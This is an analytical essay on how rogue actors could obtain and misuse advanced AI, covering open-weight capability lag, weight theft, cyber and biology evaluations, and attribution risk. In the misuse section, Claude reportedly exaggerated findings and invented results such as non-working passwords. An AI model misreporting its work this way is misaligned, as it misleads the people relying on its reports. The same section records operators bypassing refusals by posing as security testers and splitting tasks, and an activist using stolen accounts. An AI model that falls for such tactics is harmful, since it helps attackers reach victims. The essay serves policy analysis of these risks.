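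Publishing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards that come with offering it as a service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have the weights can often undo even the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on safeguards they apply before publication, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing what the model can do, or deciding not to publish the weights.

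Some Chinese companies have begun to restrict what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive cyber material from training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though he says no method eliminates the risk.

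Chinese companies publish model weights mostly for commercial reasons, but their success has made open models part of the US–China rivalry. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the US strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models, and OpenAI released two the following month. If the two countries compete for foreign users by publishing better open models, rogue actors will get better models too.

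By late 2026 the rivalry was also giving Beijing a reason to withhold model weights. In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. A ban could keep future models off the internet, but it would not affect those people have already downloaded.

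### Stealing the weights

A thief who wants a closed model has to break into the developer's network, find the weights, copy them out without being stopped, and get enough computing power to run them. Few lone individuals could do all of that. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorted attackers into five levels of ability, with professional criminal gangs only at the third and capable states at the top two.

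Developers can encrypt the weights, store them in fewer places and limit how fast data may leave the building. Limiting the speed works because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need almost twelve days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

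The rivalry makes model weights more valuable to foreign intelligence services, which are much better at stealing them than criminals are. A government that steals a model may not share it, but it may fail to guard its copy. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used one of them to lock computers in British hospitals, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. A stolen model could leak in the same way, and its original owner might not know the copy existed.

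Fear of Chinese spies gives laboratories a strong reason to pay for security, and defences built to stop a foreign intelligence service should easily stop most criminal gangs. The rivalry probably does more to keep ordinary criminals from stealing advanced AI than from obtaining it in any other way.

### Insiders

An employee or contractor with access can avoid many of these defences. A rogue actor would have to bribe, threaten or persuade such a person, or get an accomplice hired. An insider might also act alone, out of anger or conviction.

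Encryption doesn't help much against someone who holds the key, so developers need to restrict who holds it. They can require two people to approve any copying of weights, keep records that no single employee can erase, and check new staff carefully. In 2024, the American security-training company KnowBe4 found that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen identity, even though it had interviewed him four times by video.

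In the same year, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files on AI hardware and software while he secretly worked with two Chinese companies. Someone acting for a terrorist group could misuse the same kind of access, although this case did not involve model weights or a rogue actor. A race increases the risk from insiders if companies hire quickly and give new employees wide access to save time.

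Rivalry can also lead governments to screen people by nationality rather than by the risk they pose. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, whatever their record, but would not have affected an American employee who had taken a bribe.

### How far open-weight models trail

Downloading takes the least skill of these routes and leaves the developer with the least control. How much a rogue actor gains from it depends on the capability lag, the time it takes freely available models to gain an ability after a frontier model does.

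In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading models on average. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

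This is a generous test, and the lag grows to six months if Epoch requires the open-weight model to score higher outright. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out, but the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the difference between them.

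Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders may not be comparing open models with the most advanced ones. The lag also varies with the task. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, it was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

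In July, AISI reported that open models lagged by four to seven months in cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer of these simulations and they lack the active defenders that a real company might have. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results don't cover biology or any other field.

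Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6–7 months behind.

The trend is much less clear. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank from the 6–10 months it had measured for most of 2025. There are so few leading open models that one strong release can change the result, so neither change is a sound basis for predicting the lag in 2027.

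### Following one ability through 2026

AISI's best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would be expected to complete it between August and November 2026.

Kimi K3 finished the attack sooner, in July, succeeding in one of ten attempts. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the model's weights. But K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, and the best of them finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The lag was therefore about three months for finishing the attack at all, and longer for finishing it reliably.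 An attacker with time to keep trying may need to finish only once.

K3 did worse at building a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer. It never achieved full control in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20 of them. Then in August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also found, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, that GLM-5.3 could build exploits without human help. They work for Epoch AI, which sells no competing model.

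So an open-weight model had this ability four months after Anthropic announced it, at the short end of the forecast. The lag was longer counting from February, when Anthropic already had the Mythos model but had not made it public. When a developer announces a dangerous ability late, defenders get less warning than the published lag suggests.

AISI has since built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the same lag holds, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. That forecast depends on someone choosing to publish one, which the Chinese companies now removing cyber abilities from their models may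 not do.

### The unilateralist's curse

However, a single developer can make a dangerous model public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this general problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that several well-meaning developers can each publish a dangerous model, and each judges for itself whether publication would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits, and if even one is optimistic enough to publish, the model becomes public even though most of them judged correctly. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

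The same arithmetic applies to people who mean harm. If n actors each have a probability p of acting, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of misusing a model, the chance that at least one does is about 2% for two actors, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A company therefore takes a far smaller risk by giving ten vetted organizations access to a dangerous model than by giving access to a hundred equally trustworthy ones, or by publishing the model, which gives everyone access.

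It is a strong assumption that the hundred actors decide independently, because real actors read the same news, fear the same police and copy one another. Suppose instead that all hundred will act if, and only if, a particular event happens, and that the event has a 1% chance of happening. Each actor still has a 1% chance of acting, but the chance that at least one acts falls from 63% to 1%. If the event does happen, there are a hundred attacks at once. An average of one actor acts in both cases, but the links between actors concentrate the harm in a rare wave of attacks instead of scattered incidents.

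Actors can also influence each other in ways that raise the total risk. A successful attack may inspire imitators, and a developer that expects a rival to publish anyway may see no point in withholding its own model. The US–China rivalry makes this "if we don't, they will" argument more persuasive. So p isn't fixed. The risk from ten developers is lower than the formula suggests if they trust each other to keep a dangerous model closed, and higher if they expect to be undercut.

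### For and against open weights

Open models are useful for the same reasons they are hard to control. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A company can adapt one to a special task and know that the developer won't change or withdraw it. Safety researchers can examine a model's inner workings, and AISI does some of this work. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. The British financial company Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American services to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

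Defenders need capable models too. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. Project Glasswing helps organizations that Anthropic selects, and these are unlikely to include small businesses or provincial water companies.

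Another reason for countries without frontier laboratories to want open weights is that they can't count on the United States or China to keep a service running. When a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone with a downloaded model could keep working. Qi warns that safety measures focused narrowly on restriction could raise barriers for late-developing economies and widen the technology gap. But he adds that many of these countries are more exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and less able to police it, so although their people have the most to gain from open models, they may also suffer most from misuse.

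The case against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open development, replies that when everyone can see a model's weaknesses, people can fix them. That is a good argument for ordinary software, whose makers can send out updates, but an AI developer that fixes a weakness in its next model can't make a criminal switch to it. Some developers also put little into safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

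Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, reconsidered his position after a run of serious software flaws came to light in October. His best guess in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) was that more people and resources were going into patching the internet, and he saw the strain on emergency teams as a sign of "the system working".

The risk from releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model adds to what rogue actors can already download. Most models add almost nothing, because equally capable ones are already public. The argument for withholding weights applies to the few models that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability, and mainly until defenders have had time to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, though someone still has to fix each one and get the fix to users. But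 a delay also withholds the models that a company under attack would most want. It is easier to justify if far more defenders, including those outside the United States, can use the closed model in the meantime.

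## How much harm rogue actors could do with AI

The case for holding back a dangerous model depends on how much damage people would do with it. A rough way to estimate this is to multiply four numbers:

expected harm per year = N × t × s × D

N is the number of people or groups willing to do a certain kind of harm, t is the chance that each one tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. AI can affect all four, but most research is about s. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

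The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Extortion gangs | Groups that want a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Willing actors (N) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each tries in a year (t) | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of success (s) | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage per success (D) | $1 million | 10 million deaths |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | 1,000 deaths |
| With twice as many willing actors | $200 million | 2,000 deaths |
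| With strong AI help | $200 million (s = 40%) | 100,000 deaths (s = 1 in 100) |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the total, so the most important number is the one that can grow the most. The gangs already succeed one time in five, so even perfect AI help could only multiply their harm by five, and the number of gangs could also grow that much. In the second column, almost every attempt fails, so AI could multiply the chance of success by a hundred, while the number of people who want a pandemic is unlikely to grow that much. Uplift therefore matters more than the number of actors when the harm is very difficult to cause without help.

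The average in the second column is also misleading, because in most years nobody would die. With strong AI help, the chance of a successful attack would be about 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade.

The four numbers aren't independent. Terrorists mostly choose guns and bombs because they work, and a group that thought AI had made a pathogen practical might try one instead, so t would rise along with s. An attack usually has several steps, and s is the product of the chances of success at each. If an attack has five steps and a group has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about 3% of the time. AI that makes one step certain raises this to only about 6%, but AI that raises the chance at every step to 80% raises it to about 33%. A model's score on a single step is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help with the whole attack.

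### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is the easiest kind of harm to test end to end, because researchers can build a test network and let a model attack it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April 2026 results for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

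A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model that really succeeds 45% of the time could easily score three out of ten and then six, so these scores don't show that the model became twice as good in a month. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since the earlier version had failed at it completely.

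Both networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to them. It was also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. That is still worrying, because plenty of clinics and local councils have weak defences. OpenAI's newest models have since succeeded in a simulation with stronger security.

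AI models' hacking ability is clearly improving fast, though the pace is hard to measure. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but the institute's estimates for the best models are very uncertain because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

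### Spies, gangs and a lone activist

Attackers were using AI against real networks well before these tests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

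The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check everything Claude reported. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic blamed the Chinese state but did not publish its reasons. The group relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download, which suggests that criminals could copy the method.

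Some criminals were already using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation and a person with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker its investigators tracked. All the attackers below used Claude.

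| Attackers | Targets | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Took over a terabyte of data from one technology company |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Took emails, identity records and drone technology |
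| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organizations | Took student data and found previously unknown flaws in security products |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed |

Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns against so many victims would have required many skilled operators. But nobody knows what these attackers would have done without Claude. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian argues for judging how much AI helps an actor against the skill the actor already had. By that measure, ShinyHunters probably gained less than the others. It was already known for huge data thefts, so AI may mainly have made it faster. In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The ransomware seller and the lone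 activist are better examples of AI giving people abilities they might not otherwise have had.

These are also the most striking cases, so they aren't typical. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them (560) had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures include only the people Anthropic caught, so far more may have tried.

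Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's claims about misuse. The National (2026) quotes a complaint on X that the claims cannot be verified and that the media repeat them without question. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and responsible. But Microsoft provided some outside support in July 2026, when it published its own account of a method that the suspected Russian spies used to infect hotel guests' devices.

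Most successful cyberattacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords or employees who fall for a trick, according to TechUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in its latest year and judged 80 of them nationally significant. So far, AI seems to have increased the number and speed of hacking attempts more than it has introduced new kinds of damage.

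### Do the attacks come from Chinese models?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in his CNBC interview of 20 November 2026 that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gave a milder version, in which "dangerous" Chinese models are one source of cyberattacks.

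The stronger version is wrong, because the criminals, the activist and the suspected Russian spies all used Claude, an American model. So did GTG-1002, even though Anthropic believes the group works for the Chinese state and the group could presumably have used any Chinese model.

However, these cases do not show that attackers rarely use Chinese models, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Attackers who run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers are harder to catch, and nobody has published reliable figures on how often attackers use each model.

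Eight days earlier, at the Heritage Foundation in Washington, Bessent had given the example of hackers who turned off the refrigerators in French supermarkets. He said, "That was a Chinese model." *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) points out that Bessent offered no public technical evidence. Yin writes for the state-run Global Times and has an obvious reason to defend Chinese technology, but the French account doesn't support his claim either.

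France blamed a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for hacking supermarket refrigerators, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Investigators cited the computers the hackers worked from, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. Those clues help identify the hackers but don't show which AI model they used, if any. The hackers may not have needed one, since security experts thought the attack was easy and the company behind many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

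The attack still reached 700 sites, started at least 15 fires and may have cost tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and disrupted refrigerators at French blood banks. An attacker with little skill can do a lot of damage if the target is weak enough. In such cases, AI helps the attacker more by finding other weak targets than by making each attack more sophisticated.

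Bessent's argument that Chinese models lack guardrails is better, since GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. But guardrails on American models do not stop everyone. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign with stolen keys to other people's Claude accounts, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Biological weapons could kill far more people than any hack described so far. Directly testing how much AI helps people make such weapons would mean teaching them how, so researchers use harmless substitutes. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, without instructions,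 in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have ordinary internet access and the other 77 to have that plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could not measure uplift precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes, a rate more than two and a half times the other group's, to show a statistically significant benefit, so the trial could have missed a substantial one.

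Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the original comparison. Still, other results also suggest some benefit. When they divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

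The models were least useful when a task required exact genetic work, because they often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, participants with AI found it less useful than they had in week two, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the difficulty of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the necessary materials, and models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. A terrorist would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention. But a terrorist could also take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience, and use a better model.

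### What developers say about stronger models

No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models has appeared, so the main evidence about them comes from their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both began adding stricter biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

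Anthropic said in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had put stronger safeguards on such research in its latest models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. This does not show that anyone was trying to make a weapon, because legitimate scientists ask many of the same questions.

The 2025 trial tested novices, who may fail because they cannot handle the equipment or keep cells alive. A well-resourced group with a laboratory and trained staff would already have those skills, but might fail for lack of the expert advice that a strong model can give. If so, a weak result for novices is little evidence of how much AI would help the groups most likely to succeed.

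### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, was such a group, with its own laboratories and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease or biological toxins in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill as a result. At least one attempt failed because the sect used a harmless strain of the microbe.

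The sect then turned to nerve gas, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in Tokyo in 1995. Thousands more sought treatment. The sect had wanted to kill many times more people and had built a factory to produce nerve gas by the ton, but the factory never worked properly. The members made the gas for the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid.

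Some of these failures came from ignorance, and the sect could plausibly have learned from a modern model that its microbe was harmless. Others had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study, and described an organization in which secrecy and devotion to the leader got in the way of good work. A chatbot would not have made it safe for subordinates to tell the leader about problems such as leaks at his factory.

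AI would therefore probably have improved the sect's chances at some steps but not others. This limits its benefit, as in the example with five steps, unless AI helps with the steps where almost every attempt fails.

### Drones and propaganda

Most of the evidence on armed drones is about ordinary ones. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped explosives from modified, hand-flown hobby drones. AI that steers a drone after its radio link fails would make such attacks harder to stop, and the Brookings essays warn that small groups could soon use machines that find their own targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that people also tried to use Claude for weapons software, among misuse cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anyone trying to write such software would still have more to do before they had a working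 weapon.

Propagandists have used AI for longer, and there is little sign that it has won them large audiences. When OpenAI shut down five covert influence campaigns in 2024, it found that its models did not seem to have increased the campaigns' reach much. Qi similarly thinks fake videos do limited harm alone, but can destabilize a fragile society when they are part of a coordinated campaign. Governments tend to run such campaigns, and AI mainly saves them labour.

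### The sceptics' case

Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that AI will enable mass killing. A lack of information seldom stops an attacker, because materials and equipment are harder to get. Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. And very few people want to kill at random on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports the first two points, since the group had money and educated members but its biological weapons still failed.

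The trial with novices supports the point about tacit skill, but only for the models of mid-2025. The participants with AI tended to get further, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to examine. If a model can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, a novice can learn from it some of what a supervisor would otherwise teach. The novice would still need manual skills, but a patient person can practise those.

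The need for materials is a stronger obstacle, and governments can strengthen it further. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, suggests screening people who want advanced tools for making DNA. He says this is harder than guarding uranium because biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make a nuclear programme visible, and because countries have never agreed on inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons. Zheng Lefeng similarly argues that controls on nuclear material kept terrorists from getting a bomb because the material was rare and states held it, and that neither is true of AI.

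The sceptics' best evidence is the small number of willing actors. Thousands of biologists have the skill to do serious harm, and almost none ever have. The FBI held an American army scientist with both expertise and access responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. But this history mostly covers a time when few people had the skill. If AI spreads it, the number of willing actors will also depend on people who never considered biology because it was beyond them.

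No one can settle this with a number, because s is unknown and the damage could range from a handful of deaths to millions. A sceptic who thinks AI raises the chance of a successful biological attack from one in a million to one in 100,000 and a pessimist who expects one in 100 could both accept the trial's results. They disagree about whether the next few generations of models can help with all the difficult steps or only some. Repeating the trial with current models and participants who already have some laboratory training would narrow that disagreement more than further tests on written questions.

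### When wider access helps defenders

If AI makes attackers stronger, it also makes defenders stronger, and the balance between them can shift either way. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, studied what happens when attackers and defenders each invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their 2019 finding that, in hacking, a little more investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that further investment tends to help the defender once overall investment is high.

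A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance f of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the number of usable flaws is

100 × f × (1 − f)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use nine. If better tools help each find 50%, the attacker can use 25. But at 90% the attacker can again use only nine, and at 99% about one. Giving both sides better tools therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

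That result depends on the defender repairing what it finds. Suppose it repairs only half:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |

In the last column, better tools never help the defender. The balance shifts in the defender's favour only if it repairs more than half of the flaws it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the same point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes that companies will invest in defence. Many small organizations won't, or can't. French shops with obsolete refrigerators gain nothing from a model that finds flaws in their software if nobody updates it.

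A head start lets defenders greatly reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. If defenders have a model that finds 90% of flaws and repair everything it finds, attackers whose model finds only 50% can use just five of every 100 flaws. This is the reasoning behind giving a new model to trusted defenders first. Britain is trying something similar with Project DROMOS, which has used frontier AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code, according to techUK.

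Bessent argues that the best defence against Chinese models is for American labs to stay ahead. The calculation only partly supports this. A lead helps if defenders use the better model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get an equivalent one. Open-weight models take some months to catch up. A lead doesn't help organizations that lack access to the leading model or the staff to make the fixes. The National Cyber Security Centre also warns of a widening gap between organizations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security.

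The term "offence–defence balance" can be confusing because people use it for several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an operation among its meanings. AI could increase the number of successful break-ins in a country while reducing the damage from each, for instance because companies notice them sooner. The paper questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to help the defender in either case.

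Biology is a less hopeful case. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide and programmers fix them once they are public. An army gains much less from publishing a map of its minefields. Publishing how to make a pathogen more dangerous is more like publishing that map, because people can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be fixed. Even a fast vaccine takes months to develop, test and produce, while the disease spreads.

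Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of more investment varied widely between technologies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies this to AI, with the example that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In that case, a lead in AI would offer little protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though the report treats the larger question as open.

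Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and early testing of waste water would all reduce the damage from a pathogen that nobody had anticipated, and none of them requires AI. Until these defences are common, the case for restricting the most capable models to vetted users is stronger for biology than for hacking. Restricting hacking models would keep them from small companies that need to repair their software, and biology has no equivalent group.

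## What the two governments can do together about rogue actors

A rogue actor could cause far more harm than the attack itself if the victim's government blamed another country. In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan describes an attacker who strikes one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. The United States and China both have good reason to prevent this, however hard they compete over AI.

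Governments have suspected the wrong country before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Defense Department computers, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The FBI soon traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and one in Israel. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea using software with forged clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

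### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a criminal gang uses a Chinese open-weight model, running on rented computers, to break into a chain of hospitals in Ohio and lock the patient records. Within hours the hospitals are sending ambulances elsewhere, and a patient dies on the way to another city. At this point the hospitals know only that someone has attacked them.

By the next day, investigators have traced the attack to a server in Shenzhen and found Chinese comments in the attackers' code. Anyone could have rented the server or asked a chatbot to write the comments. But American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside US energy and water systems, so Washington already has a reason to suspect Beijing.

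Some invented numbers show how much such clues could mislead. Before seeing them, officials think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese state is responsible and a 70% chance that criminals are. They expect clues like these in 90% of Chinese state attacks and 30% of criminal ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that the Chinese state is responsible:

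(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56

If criminals also planted such clues in 90% of their attacks, the clues would be useless to investigators and the probability would stay at 30%. AI makes it easier to imitate another country's hackers, and officials who don't allow for that will be too confident.

On the third day, the president's advisers propose disabling computers that belong to Chinese intelligence. If they think punishing an innocent country is as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, they should act whenever the probability that China is guilty is above 50%. At 56% they go ahead, with a 44% chance that China is innocent. If it is, Beijing sees an unprovoked attack and has to decide how to respond.

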